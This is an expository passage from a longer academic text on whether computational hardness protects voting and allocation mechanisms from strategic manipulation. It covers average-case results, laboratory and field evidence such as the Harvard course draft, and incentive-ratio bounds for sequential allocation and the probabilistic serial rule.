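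Even here, the hardness has limits. Bredereck and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the combination of the number of manipulators and the number of different utility values, at least if ties always go in the coalition's favour or always against it. A small coalition whose members rate every candidate from one to five might therefore find its best strategy quickly. And if the members can pay one another, they can maximise their total utility instead, which avoids the hard problem.

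### What would support the defence

NP-hardness for a small, fixed value of the parameter would be the most useful result for a designer, as with weighted votes and three candidates. Unless P = NP, no such result is possible for sequential allocation when the parameter is the number of agents, the number of picks or the maximum range, because polynomial-time algorithms exist for every fixed value of each.

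An explicit lower bound on the running time would be the next best thing. If the assumption about clique is true, W[1]-hardness shows only that the exponent of m cannot stay constant as the number of agents grows. The exponent could grow so slowly that it is still 2 or 3 for 12 agents. Even a proof that every algorithm needs at least m<sup>n/2</sup> steps in the worst case would not show that the 12-agent draft is protected, since 180<sup>6</sup> steps take less than ten hours at a billion steps a second.

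The bound would also have to hold when all the parameters that are small in practice are small together. Otherwise a manipulator could exploit any combination that makes her problem easy, such as a small number of agents whose preferences are similar. It would also have to cover lies that are good but not optimal, as the result on swapping neighbouring entries does for bribery. In sequential allocation, an honest report already gives an agent at least half her highest possible utility, so what matters is how much of the remaining gain she can get with a quick search.

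A theorem that met all these conditions would still guarantee only that some drafts of the relevant size are hard to manipulate. The designer would also need evidence that her agents' preferences produce hard cases.

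## Is manipulation hard in typical cases, or only in the worst case?

In voting, theorems and experiments suggest that hard cases of manipulation are uncommon. These theorems do not cover allocation, where the evidence is much more limited.

### What cryptography requires

Cryptography also relies on hard problems, but it needs them to be hard in almost every instance. A cipher that an attacker could break for one key in ten would be useless, even if breaking it for the other nine took centuries. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that most instances are hard, and the hard ones may be very rare.

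Factoring seems hard in the worst case, but finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even. Cryptographers therefore multiply two large random primes, because such products seem to be the hardest numbers to factor. A mechanism designer cannot choose hard instances this way, because the instances come from people's preferences.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, call worst-case hardness a "leaky barrier" if fast algorithms often find a manipulation. They accept that no rule can be hard to manipulate in every election, because a manipulator could carry a small database of elections and their solutions. But they ask whether a rule could be hard to manipulate in, say, 99% of cases. They mention that a rule could achieve this by counting a ballot only if it contains the answer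 to a hard factoring problem. Honest voters would then have to solve the problem too.

### Algorithms that usually succeed

An algorithm that works on most elections might still fail on the difficult ones. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, therefore tested an algorithm on a distribution of elections chosen to be difficult. They called a distribution a junta if a few powerful instances represent all the others. It has to meet three basic conditions:

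- The problem is still NP-hard when restricted to instances that can occur.
- Neither "yes" nor "no" is almost always the right answer.
- No instance that can occur has a vanishingly small probability, so the hard ones cannot hide in a negligible corner.

For coalitions in elections, they also required that the distribution treat all the target's rivals alike and that the coalition never be able to win by casting identical ballots.

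In Procaccia and Rosenschein's greedy algorithm, the manipulators fill in their ballots one after another. Each ranks the target candidate first and the others in increasing order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival comes last. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that for rules such as Borda and veto, with a fixed number of candidates, the algorithm fails on only a small share of instances drawn from a junta distribution, and that this share shrinks at least as fast as 1 over some polynomial. Manipulating these rules is NP-hard when votes have different weights, even with three candidates.

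The greedy algorithm can fail under the veto rule, as in this example. Five manipulators with weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 want candidate a to win. The other voters have cast vetoes with a total weight of 5 against a and none against b or c, and a loses ties. The algorithm assigns the manipulators' vetoes to b, c, b, c and b in turn. This puts 7 against b and 5 against c, so c ties with a and wins. If the two heaviest manipulators had vetoed b and the others c, each rival would have had 6 against it and a would have won. If a had started with only 4 against it, the greedy ballots would have worked, because the algorithm fails only when the coalition needs an almost exact split.

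*On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* objects to the term "average-case complexity" for such results. That term normally refers to the average running time of an algorithm that is always right, whereas Procaccia and Rosenschein measured how often a fast algorithm is right. Even if a fast algorithm fails on only one instance in n, solving every instance correctly still takes at least 2<sup>n</sup>/n steps on average if the failed instances take 2<sup>n</sup> steps each. The paper also constructs a distribution for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, to argue that the three basic conditions are too weak on their own. But a manipulator cares about how often the algorithm is right, and the greedy algorithm also usually succeeds on uniformly random instances.

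Conitzer and Sandholm took a different route, which does not depend on a particular distribution or voting rule. Their algorithm looks for two candidates that the manipulators could elect:

1. Choose any ballots for the manipulators and see who wins. Call the winner w.
2. For each other candidate x, let all the manipulators rank x first and w last, and see who wins.
3. Stop as soon as someone other than w wins.

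With m candidates, this takes at most m runs of the voting rule. It finds every candidate the manipulators can elect if two conditions hold. First, there are exactly two such candidates. Second, the election is weakly monotone, meaning that if x can win at all, w does not win when every manipulator ranks x first and w last. A voting rule therefore cannot be hard to manipulate in most cases if most of its manipulable elections meet both conditions.

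Conitzer and Sandholm argue that sensible rules will meet both conditions, weak monotonicity and exactly two possible winners. Ranking a candidate higher should help that candidate, and in a large election a near tie for first place is much less likely among three candidates than between two. If 95% of manipulable elections are weakly monotone and 90% have exactly two possible winners, at least 85% have both properties. In their simulations, common rules met the conditions in a large fraction of cases. The algorithm does not extend to three possible winners, because deciding whether a weighted coalition can elect a given candidate is then NP-complete even for Borda and veto.

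### How often a random lie pays

Another approach is to count the elections in which a voter would gain by lying. The original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved in 2008 that there are many more when a rule chooses between three alternatives. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011), the full version written with Keller, considers a randomly chosen voter who submits a random ranking instead of her true one. If the other votes are also random, and the rule is neither close to a dictatorship nor close to having only two possible winners, she gains with a probability of at least the order of 1/n for n voters. But three alternatives have only six rankings, so a voter could easily try them all.

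Isaksson, Kindeler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result in 2010 to four or more alternatives. They assumed that the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike. Let q be the number of alternatives, and let ε be the smallest share of elections whose result would have to change to make the rule depend on a single voter. If every voter's ranking is uniformly random, the probability that somebody can gain by lying is at least

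$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3 q^{30}}.$$

The proof treats every possible set of ballots as a point. Two points are neighbours if they differ in one voter's ballot. The winner changes from A to B between some neighbours and from C to D between others. Isaksson and colleagues joined each pair of the first kind to each pair of the second by a path that changes the ballots step by step. In the first part of the path, no voter's order of A and B changes. If the winner still switches between A and B, the voter who changed her ballot could gain by lying, as in the proof of the original theorem. In the second part, no voter's order of C and D changes, and the same argument applies to them.

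Otherwise, the path passes through a point where changing just two voters' ballots can produce at least three different winners. Fixing everyone else's ballots gives a two-voter rule, which the original theorem shows is manipulable. Every path therefore leads to a manipulable election. Since only a limited number of paths can lead to the same election, there must be many manipulable elections.

The lies in this theorem are also simple. The voter only has to reorder four alternatives that are adjacent in her true ranking. There are at most 24(q − 3) ways to do this, which is 408 for 20 alternatives, compared with 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible rankings. A voter who knows the other ballots can test all 408, or try them at random until one works. Random guessing is therefore a fast manipulation algorithm in every election counted in the bound.

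Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed the assumption of neutrality in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. This matters because many ordinary rules cannot be neutral if they also treat all voters alike. Suppose two voters disagree about two alternatives and the rule picks a. If the voters swap ballots, a must still win because the rule treats them alike. But swapping the names of the alternatives produces the same two ballots, so a neutral rule would have to pick b. Some elections are not neutral for other reasons, such as when the ballot still lists an ineligible candidate.

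### What the bounds amount to

The table shows what these theorems guarantee for 100 voters and four alternatives. Isaksson and colleagues also proved a simpler bound that is stronger for fewer than 20 alternatives. In Mossel and Rácz's bound, ε measures the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule.

| Theorem | Minimum share of elections that are manipulable | 100 voters, 4 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
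| Isaksson and colleagues, simpler bound | ε<sup>2</sup> / (2n<sup>3</sup>q<sup>6</sup>(q!)<sup>2</sup>) | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> ε<sup>2</sup> |
| Isaksson and colleagues, main bound | ε<sup>2</sup> / (10<sup>4</sup>n<sup>3</sup>q<sup>30</sup>) | 10<sup>−28</sup> ε<sup>2</sup> |
| Mossel and Rácz | ε<sup>15</sup> / (10<sup>39</sup>n<sup>67</sup>q<sup>166</sup>) | 10<sup>−273</sup> ε<sup>15</sup> |

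Since ε is at most 1, the most the main bound can guarantee is that about one election in 10<sup>28</sup> is manipulable.

By the standards of cryptography, the theorems still show that computational hardness is not an adequate defence. Cryptographers normally consider a scheme broken if a fast attack succeeds with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the key gets longer. All the bounds except the simpler one are polynomial in both n and q, so unless a voting rule is close to strategyproof, its share of easily manipulable elections cannot shrink faster than every polynomial. But a real election has a fixed number of voters, and for 100 voters a lower bound of 10<sup>−28</sup> has no practical use.

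In *Election Manipulation*, a short overview of this work, Mossel and Rácz conclude that manipulation is "easy on average". This goes further than the theorems, which would still hold if 99% of manipulable elections were hard to manipulate, provided the remaining 1% were numerous enough.

The tiny numbers also say little about how often manipulation is really possible. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimize their bound, and Isaksson and colleagues were not even sure that the true share falls as the number of alternatives grows. For common rules, a much better estimate is now available. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proved that with uniformly random votes and a fixed number of alternatives, the chance that a single voter can manipulate is of the order of

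$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Xia's theorem covers Borda, plurality, Copeland, maximin and the single transferable vote, among others. The probability that an opportunity to manipulate exists is on the order of one in ten for 100 voters and one in a thousand for a million, though the constants that the formula leaves out may be very large or small when there are many alternatives. Such opportunities are therefore far more common under these rules than the general theorems guarantee, but Xia's theorem does not show how hard they are to find.

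### When a coalition is large enough

The square root arises because random votes tend to cancel out. If n voters each choose between two candidates by flipping a coin, the winner's lead is typically around √n votes. With 10,000 voters the lead is about 100, so a coalition of five can rarely change the winner, while one of 1,000 nearly always can. Xia showed that each additional manipulator, up to about √n of them, raises the chance of success by on the order of 1/√n.

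Procaccia and Rosenschein found this threshold for scoring rules in 2007, and Xia and Conitzer extended it to almost all common rules in 2008. In their model, votes are independent and every candidate has a reasonable chance of winning. A coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the result, and one much larger can almost always elect anyone it likes. Conitzer and Walsh write that one can "eyeball" whether a coalition is likely to succeed by comparing its size with that of the electorate. Computational hardness therefore adds little protection unless the coalition's size is close to √n.

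Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) studied this middle range in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*. They proved that for a coalition of c√n voters, the chance of success rises smoothly as c increases. They take this as a sign that even these cases may be easy, because the hardest instances of NP-hard problems often occur where the probability of a solution changes abruptly. For example, as one adds clauses to a random 3-SAT formula, it switches abruptly from almost certainly having a solution to almost certainly having none, and the formulas near the switch are the hardest to solve. Problems with smooth transitions are often easy, but this pattern among known problems doesn't prove that manipulation is easy here.

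These results depend heavily on the election being close. Suppose a million voters each have a 52% chance of preferring one of two candidates. The expected lead is 40,000 votes, so even a coalition of 5,000, five times √n, has practically no chance of success. In Xia's more general model, the chance of success can fall exponentially with the number of voters when the votes lean clearly towards one candidate. But Xia also showed that if an adversary can first alter a fixed share of the votes, however small, the chance need not shrink as the electorate grows. Xia included this adversary because real votes are not independent.

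### Experiments on hard voting rules

Theorems about large elections leave out constants, so Walsh argued for measuring the difficulty of manipulation directly. Walsh tested the single transferable vote with one manipulator and the veto rule with a coalition whose votes had different weights. Both manipulation problems are NP-hard. The votes were uniformly random, correlated, or taken from real voting records. To generate correlated votes, Walsh drew rankings from an urn and returned each one with extra copies, which made it more likely to be drawn again.

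Walsh used a recursive algorithm to look for manipulations of the single transferable vote. Its worst-case running time grows as 1.62<sup>m</sup> for m candidates, a factor of about 10<sup>21</sup> for 100 candidates, yet it could often find a manipulation in a reasonable time even with hundreds of candidates.

Almost all the elections in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) were easy, but Walsh did find some hard cases. These were "hung" elections under the veto rule, in which highly correlated votes left the result finely balanced. Adding a single voter whose vote was unrelated to the others made the problem easy again. This fits the earlier example, where the greedy algorithm fails only if the coalition has to split its weight almost exactly.

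Walsh reports in a later survey that Coleman and Teague could not manipulate most random elections under the single transferable vote with a simple greedy heuristic. Manipulating this rule seems to take a proper search, though usually a short one. Greedy methods do better under Borda, even though it is NP-hard for two voters to work out a joint manipulation. A greedy method by Zuckerman and colleagues never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. Walsh and colleagues tested two other greedy methods on random elections, which found the best manipulation in the vast majority of cases.

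Structure in people's preferences can also remove hardness. If the candidates lie on a line and voters' preferences are like those in the earlier tax-rate example, manipulating the veto rule with weighted votes takes only polynomial time, although manipulating the single transferable vote remains NP-hard. If each voter instead vetoes three candidates, the problem is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more. A designer therefore cannot assume that realistic preferences are harder to exploit than random ones, or that adding candidates makes an election harder to manipulate.

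### What carries over to allocation

The quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem do not apply to allocation, for the same reason that the original does not. They average over elections in which voters can rank the alternatives in any way, and agents who care only about their own items never have most of those rankings.

Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm does not carry over well either. It relies on the manipulators being able to bring about only two outcomes, but agent 1 in the earlier four-item example can obtain three different bundles, and could obtain many more in a longer draft. The square-root threshold has no obvious counterpart, because an agent in a draft always influences what she receives, whereas a voter matters only when an election is close. However, Procaccia and Rosenschein designed their three basic conditions to apply to any mechanism, so researchers could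 use them to study allocation.

Simulations of allocation mechanisms, such as the one behind the 99% figure for the probabilistic serial rule, have mostly measured how often agents could gain by manipulating, rather than how long it takes to find a manipulation that works. Walsh wrote in 2011 that it remained to be seen whether the stable matching mechanism based on the single transferable vote was hard to manipulate on average.

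For a very small draft, one can work out the average case by hand. Take four items and the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, and let agent 1 rank the items a, b, c, d. Agents 2 and 3 can each have any of 24 rankings, which makes 576 combinations:

| Agent 1's best option | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, whatever her exact values | 432 | 75% |
| A lie that gets her a better bundle without a trade-off | 112 | 19% |
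| Honesty or a lie that involves a trade-off, depending on her values | 32 | 6% |

In the last row, agent 1 can exchange a and d for b and c, as in the original example. This benefits her only if b and c together are worth more to her than a and d. If all combinations are equally likely, opportunities to gain without a trade-off are at least three and a half times as common as those that require one. This matters because only lies that involve a trade-off are hard to find, as explained earlier.

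If agents 2 and 3 have the same ranking, they behave like a single opponent and the last row disappears, so similar preferences may make the hard kind of lie even rarer. But longer drafts give agent 1 more turns and more trade-offs, and the proportions could be very different with 12 agents and 180 items. A direct test would be to time the known manipulation algorithms on drafts with realistic preferences, as Walsh did for elections.

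## Do real participants need to solve the hard problem?

Agents who cannot find their best lie may still lie, because a lesser lie can also benefit them and a simple rule may be enough to find one. The argument that hardness protects a mechanism depends on these agents reporting honestly. Students at Harvard Business School used a simple rule to manipulate a course draft. Their lies made the results worse, but the results were still better on average than those of a strategyproof alternative.

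### A simple lie in a course draft

In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2012) studied the draft that the school used to allocate second-year courses. About 900 students needed ten courses each, and every student submitted a ranking. A computer drew a random order of students and gave each student one course per round, reversing the order after every round. The draft is a form of sequential allocation in which several students can take the same course. Finding the best report is NP-hard for sequential allocation in general, although the proofs described earlier use other picking sequences.

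Suppose three students need two courses each, and courses A, B, C and D have two places each. Student 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, student 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, and student 3 ranks them A, C, D, B. If everyone is honest, students 1 and 3 fill course A in the first round, and student 2 gets B and C. She didn't need to pick B first, because it would still have had a place for her in the second round. If she asks for A first, she gets both A and B unless the random order puts her last. In that case, she gets B and C as before.

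In the working-paper version, Budish and Cantillon (2010) proved that this kind of lie never hurts a student if the class is so large that she cannot affect when courses fill. She takes her ten favourite courses and moves those that might fill ahead of those that never do, keeping her true order within each group. She can still get the courses that never fill, and she asks for the others sooner, so she may gain some of her top ten in place of courses outside it and never loses any.

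This rule may not give her the best report, because the best order for the popular courses depends on when each one fills, how much she values it and how much risk she is willing to take. But to use the rule, she only needs to know which courses might fill.

A student in a large class can easily find even her best report if she knows when each course will fill and when her turns will come. In the method from Budish and Cantillon's web appendix (2011), she goes down her true ranking and assigns each course to her latest free turn before it fills, skipping the course if there is no such turn. Suppose she has three turns, and her favourite course fills after the third, her second choice between the first and second, and her third choice between the second and third. The method has her ask for her second choice first, then her third choice, then her favourite, and she gets all three. The NP-hardness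 proofs rely on a manipulator whose picks change what the other agents take, but one student among 900 has little effect on what the others take.

### What the students reported

To detect lies, Budish and Cantillon needed to know what the students really wanted. In early May 2005, 460 students had ranked their five favourite courses in a voluntary survey. The whole class then took part in a trial run of the draft, and the school published how oversubscribed each course was. In July, students submitted the rankings used in the real draft.

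Budish and Cantillon treated the May survey as honest and compared it with the July rankings. Demand had changed significantly for 41 of the 83 courses that appeared in both. Among the 47 courses that had not filled in the trial run, demand fell for 26 and rose for none. Among the 12 most oversubscribed courses, it rose for seven and fell for none.

A survey the following January suggests that the July rankings were strategic. If students had instead changed their minds about the courses, perhaps because they took popularity as a sign of quality, the change should have lasted. But demand in January differed from the May survey for only 16% of courses, with no systematic link to popularity. Only 163 students answered the January survey, so it could have missed some changes.

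In July, 82% of the students submitted rankings that met conditions any best response must satisfy. This doesn't show that they had found their best responses, because the conditions don't specify how to order the popular courses. Some students also misjudged demand. They ranked courses lower that had looked safe in the trial run, and some missed out when those courses filled in July.

### What the lies cost

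Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft with honest and actual reports, and compared both with random serial dictatorship. This is the strategyproof random priority mechanism described earlier, with each student choosing all ten courses in one turn. For the honest reports, they used the May survey for each student's top five courses and the July ranking for the rest. This understates the lying, because it treats the July order of the other courses as honest. These are the final figures from the web appendix:

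| Mechanism | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of courses received | Students who get all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest reports | 82.2% | 7.66 | 1.5% |
| Draft, actual reports | 63.3% | 7.99 | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 49.0% | 8.74 | 29.7% |

A lower average rank is better, and the best possible is 5.5.

Lying hurt students who liked popular courses, because others asked for those courses earlier than they would have honestly. A student can't counter this by exaggerating how much she likes her favourite course, since an honest report already puts it first. In the working paper, the two most popular courses were the true first choices of half the students but received 68% of first choices in July. About a quarter of the places in those courses therefore went to students who preferred something else. Regardless of their exact values and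 attitudes to risk, 45% of students were worse off than if everyone had been honest, and only 5% were better off. For most of the others, the rankings alone weren't enough to tell whether they were better or worse off.

The lies also led to allocations that students could have improved by trading. On average, they could have traded 15% of places in ways that benefited everyone involved. The figure was 6% under stricter tests of which trades were beneficial, but honest reports would have left no one-for-one trades of this kind.

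### Why the draft still did better

Under random serial dictatorship, a lucky student takes her tenth choice before an unlucky one can take her first. Budish and Cantillon call this "callousness". They measured its effect in a simple model with S students who need m courses each, and mS courses with one place each. If preferences are random and everyone is honest, the expected share of students who get their favourite course is

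$$1-\frac{S-1}{2Sm}$$

in the draft, but only

$$1-\frac{S-1}{2S}$$

under random serial dictatorship. On average, (S − 1)/2 students come before any given student. By her first turn, each of them has taken one course in the draft, but m courses under random serial dictatorship. For a large class in which everyone needs ten courses, the shares are about 95% and 50%.

At Harvard, lying worsened the average rank by 0.33, while switching to random serial dictatorship would have worsened it by another 0.75. In the working paper, 81% of students would have preferred the manipulated draft if they were risk-neutral and cared only about average rank. A student willing to gamble might have preferred random serial dictatorship, which would have given her a nearly 30% chance of getting all ten of her favourite courses. The comparison also leaves out the time students spent on strategy.

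The results depend on honest answers to the May survey, but the web appendix includes a simulation that doesn't use survey data. In it, 1,000 artificial students exaggerate how much they like popular courses. This lowers the share who get their favourite course from 99% to 87%, while the share under random serial dictatorship is 30%.

Computational hardness did not stop these students from manipulating the draft. Their manipulation caused harm but did not ruin the draft, and a designer choosing between these two mechanisms could reasonably prefer the draft without expecting hardness to prevent manipulation.

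### Why people fail to manipulate

People sometimes pass up profitable lies that are easy to find. In a laboratory experiment, Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had groups of three choose between four alternatives under the Borda rule, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places on each ballot. The voters' payoffs gave them these preferences:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d
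- Voter 2: b, a, c, d
- Voter 3: c, b, a, d

If everyone votes honestly, candidate b beats candidate a by 10 points to 9. Voter 1 can get candidate a elected by submitting the ranking a, d, c, b, which leaves a with 9 points and b and c with 8 each. This raises her payoff from 9 to 14 units of the experiment's currency. She has only 24 possible ballots, so computation is hardly an obstacle.

Some participants in voter 1's role knew the others' preferences but not their votes. Depending on the payoffs, only 11% or 17% of them cast a ballot that would have elected *a* if the others voted honestly. When participants in this role also knew the others' votes, 50% or 52% of those who could gain by lying did so.

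Most voters who didn't know the others' votes also lied. About 24% submitted their true rankings, while 47% put b, their second choice, first. If the others were honest, putting b first gave b a lead of 11 points to 8. The profitable lie would have won by a single point, so one unexpected vote could have elected c, which was worth only 3 to voter 1. These voters seem to have lied to avoid a bad result rather than to get the best one.

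People may misreport their preferences even when they can't tell which lie would benefit them. In a follow-up experiment where nobody knew anything about the other voters' preferences, 27% of those in the roles of voters 2 and 3 still submitted false rankings. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who have made the effort to attend an experiment find it hard to just report their preferences.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, found a similar pattern when comparing three voting rules in the laboratory. Participants cast best responses and honest votes most often under plurality and least often under Borda. Difficulty in finding the best ballot evidently did not make them more honest.

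Kube and Puppe regard their rate of about 50% as an upper limit for real settings, because those are more complex and involve less experienced people. The Harvard draft gives reason to doubt this, since its students had a trial run, published demand figures, two months to think and a lot at stake.

### What a manipulator needs to know

The hardness results assume that the manipulator knows all the other reports, and defenders of hardness can argue that knowing less only makes her task harder. This is true of finding the exact best report in the worst case. Being certain of the other reports is one possible state of belief, so a method that worked for all beliefs would also solve the problem with full information.

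Critics can reply that limited information changes the task. An agent with only a rough idea of demand cannot exploit the detailed interactions that make the full-information problem hard, but she may still know enough to find a useful lie. The Harvard students did not know one another's rankings, but they could find useful lies because they knew which courses had been oversubscribed. Kube and Puppe's results give the defenders some support, since uncertainty greatly reduced manipulation, though it didn't make the voters honest. But risk seems to have deterred those voters, and a designer could create risk without an NP-hard problem.

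Rough information also helps agents manipulate the rank-minimising mechanism, which gives each agent one item and minimises the average rank of the items they receive. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank three items x, z, y, and agent 3 ranks them y, x, z. Agent 3 gets y, and the mechanism can give x to either of the others, because the ranks add up to 4 either way. Agent 1 can instead report x, y, z, which moves her fallback, z, below an item that someone else wants. Giving her z would then raise the total to 5, so she gets x for certain.

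In *Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism*, Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a rule of thumb. An agent honestly ranks the few items she would accept, then fills the rest of her list with items that have more first-choice applicants than places, starting with the most popular. She only needs to know how popular the items are. The rule may not give her the best report, which is difficult to work out because it depends on how the other agents' preferences are related.

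Tasnim and colleagues tested the rule in simulated markets and on the real preferences of 7,500 students in Amsterdam's school choice system. Agents who used it always got a better average rank than honest ones, although the rule was risky for those who would accept only their first choice. The mechanism gave a better average rank than random serial dictatorship in most cases, but did worse in some competitive markets when at least half the agents used the rule to try to get their first choice or one of their top two. Because the lies were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many families would use the rule.

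Software could also learn such rules from experience. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) study whether neural networks can learn to manipulate elections with only partial information about the other votes. They point out that people might use such a network to help them vote. The voter would then need neither the full set of ballots nor an algorithm that always finds the best lie.

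Manipulation based on poor information can even be beneficial. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) reports simulations of the Borda rule in which strategic voting led to better outcomes by a utilitarian standard than honest voting, even when voters acted on unreliable signals about one another's preferences. One reason is that strategic votes can reflect how strongly people feel, which honest rankings do not show.

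### Who can manipulate

In 2008, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed how school choice in Boston treated families who did not know how to manipulate it. Under the mechanism they studied, each school first admits students who ranked it first, then those who ranked it second, and so on. Priorities such as living nearby decide between students who gave the school the same rank. A sincere family that fails to get a popular first choice may find that its second choice is already full. A sophisticated family can avoid this by putting a good school that it expects to get at the top of its list. Pathak and Sönmez showed that, in equilibrium, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice.

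Families could manipulate this mechanism without solving an NP-hard problem, but they had to understand how it worked. Making manipulation computationally hard would not remove the advantage of understanding the mechanism, and could also favour those with good software. If a mechanism can be manipulated, it may be fairer if everyone can find the useful lies. The Harvard draft came fairly close to this, because the simple lie was easy to work out and the school gave the same figures to any student who asked.

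Budish and Cantillon proposed having a computer strategise for everyone. In their "proxy draft", students submit rankings and the computer draws a random picking order. It then predicts when each course will fill, works out the best picks for each student, and adjusts its predictions until they match the result. If there are so many students that none of them can affect when courses fill, students do best by submitting their true rankings.

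In simulations with the Harvard data, average results under the proxy draft fell between those of the original draft with honest reports and with actual reports. According to the web appendix, 60% of students would prefer the proxy draft to the manipulated one if they were risk-neutral and cared only about average rank, while 39% would prefer the manipulated one. The computer has to solve the manipulation problem for every student, so the proposal is practical only because that problem is easy in a large class.

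## Does limiting the gain protect better than hardness?

A designer can look for a mechanism under which lies bring little gain, carry a risk or do not look profitable, instead of one that makes them hard to find. The theorems for these approaches hold however much computing power the agents have. The protection varies a lot between mechanisms and is weaker for drafts than for the probabilistic serial rule.

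### The incentive ratio

The incentive ratio of a mechanism is the largest factor by which an agent can multiply her utility by misreporting. Let $t_i$ be agent i's true preferences, $r_i$ her report, $r_{-i}$ the others' reports and $M_i$ what the mechanism gives her. The ratio is

$$\sup \frac{u_i(M_i(r_i, r_{-i}))}{u_i(M_i(t_i, r_{-i}))},$$

where "sup" means the largest value that the fraction reaches or approaches in any instance. A strategyproof mechanism has a ratio of 1. Ning Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Jie Zhang introduced the measure in 2011 for markets in which buyers spend fixed budgets.

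The definition assumes that the manipulator knows every other report and always finds her best lie. If she lacks information or computing power, she can only gain less.

### Less than double in a draft

Flammini and Gilbert proved that in sequential allocation, a manipulator with additive utilities always gets less than twice the utility she would get by acting honestly. Xiao and Ling found the same bound independently. Flammini and Gilbert's proof is by induction on the number of turns she has.

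With one turn, she cannot gain at all. With k turns, let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the items she picks honestly and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the items she gets with her best lie, both in the order she picks them. Now consider a smaller draft without her first turn and without the item $x_1$:

- If she is honest, she gets $x_2, \dots, x_k$, because everyone faces the same choices as they did after she took $x_1$.
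- If she lies, she can still get all of $y_2, \dots, y_k$ except at most one. Dropping her first turn costs her none of them, because the others never run through their lists any faster. Removing $x_1$ may make someone take a different item, but at any point this changes the set of missing items by only one.

If the bound holds for k − 1 turns, the items she can still get by lying are worth less than twice $x_2, \dots, x_k$. At most two items are missing from her original lie, $y_1$ and one other. Each is worth at most as much as $x_1$, which was her favourite of everything available on her first turn. Therefore

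$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u(y_i) < 2\sum_{i=2}^{k} u(x_i) + 2u(x_1) = 2\sum_{i=1}^{k} u(x_i).$$

No smaller bound is possible. In the earlier four-item example, let agent 1 value a, b, c and d at 1, 1 − ε, 1 − 2ε and 0, where ε is a small positive number. She gets {a, d}, worth 1, if she reports honestly and {b, c}, worth 2 − 3ε, if she tells the lie. If ε is 0.01, the lie raises her utility from 1 to 1.97.

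Two agents and three items are enough to get this close to 2. In the earlier draft with the sequence A, B, A, let A value x, y and z at 1, 1 − ε and 0, while B ranks them y, z, x. If A is honest, she gets x and z, worth 1. If she takes y first, she gets y and x, worth 2 − ε. Anyone who knows B's ranking can find this lie in seconds. By contrast, in Flammini and Gilbert's draft based on finding ten mutual friends, the hard-to-find lie adds less than 1% to the manipulator's utility. So hardness can prevent tiny gains but fail to prevent the largest ones.

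### Can a fair mechanism do better?

Tao and Yang (2023) proved in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond* that every deterministic mechanism that is always envy-free up to one item has an incentive ratio of at least 1.5. Round-robin meets this fairness standard with a ratio of 2, so a better deterministic mechanism could lower the ratio to 1.5 at best.

One step of Tao and Yang's proof shows where the limit comes from. Suppose two agents each value four items equally, so a fair mechanism gives each agent two, with a and b going to agent 1. Now suppose agent 1 actually values only a and b, and values b 1.5 times as much as a. If the mechanism gave her only b, she could claim to value all four items equally and get both a and b, which would multiply her utility by 5/3. A mechanism with a ratio below 1.5 must therefore give her both items when she is honest.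 The proof continues through a chain of such cases until the requirements contradict one another.

The bound of 2 also depends on how agents value bundles. With submodular utilities, like those of a team that has little use for a second goalkeeper, Tao and Yang's version of round-robin has a ratio of n for n agents, so the limit weakens as the number of agents grows. If a bundle's value is the product of its items' values, no mechanism that is even approximately envy-free up to one item has a finite ratio.

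### Smaller gains under the probabilistic serial rule

*Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that the ratio for this rule is 3/2 when there are at least as many agents as items. The paper first proves that the worst case arises when the manipulator values some items at almost 1 and the others at almost 0. Her utility is then roughly the time she spends eating items she wants.

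If the agent is honest, she eats items she wants continuously until they run out at time T, so her utility is T. If she lies, her utility cannot exceed the time when those items run out, and they cannot last longer than they would if she ate nothing. Suppose at least two other agents are eating each of her items when it runs out. Without her, they could finish her share in half the time she spent on it, so the items she wants would last until 1.5T at most. The cases in which only one other agent shares an item with her need a longer argument.

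An example with 100 agents and 100 items comes close to the limit. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items from 1 to 100. The other 98 agents do the same, except that they put item 1 last. Agent 1 wants only the first 49 items. If she is honest, she and agent 2 share item 1, and by the time they finish it the others have eaten everything else she wants, so her utility is 0.5. If she instead eats with the others first and then returns to what is left of item 1, her utility is about 0.74. The ratio of the second utility to the first approaches 1.5 as the number of agents grows.

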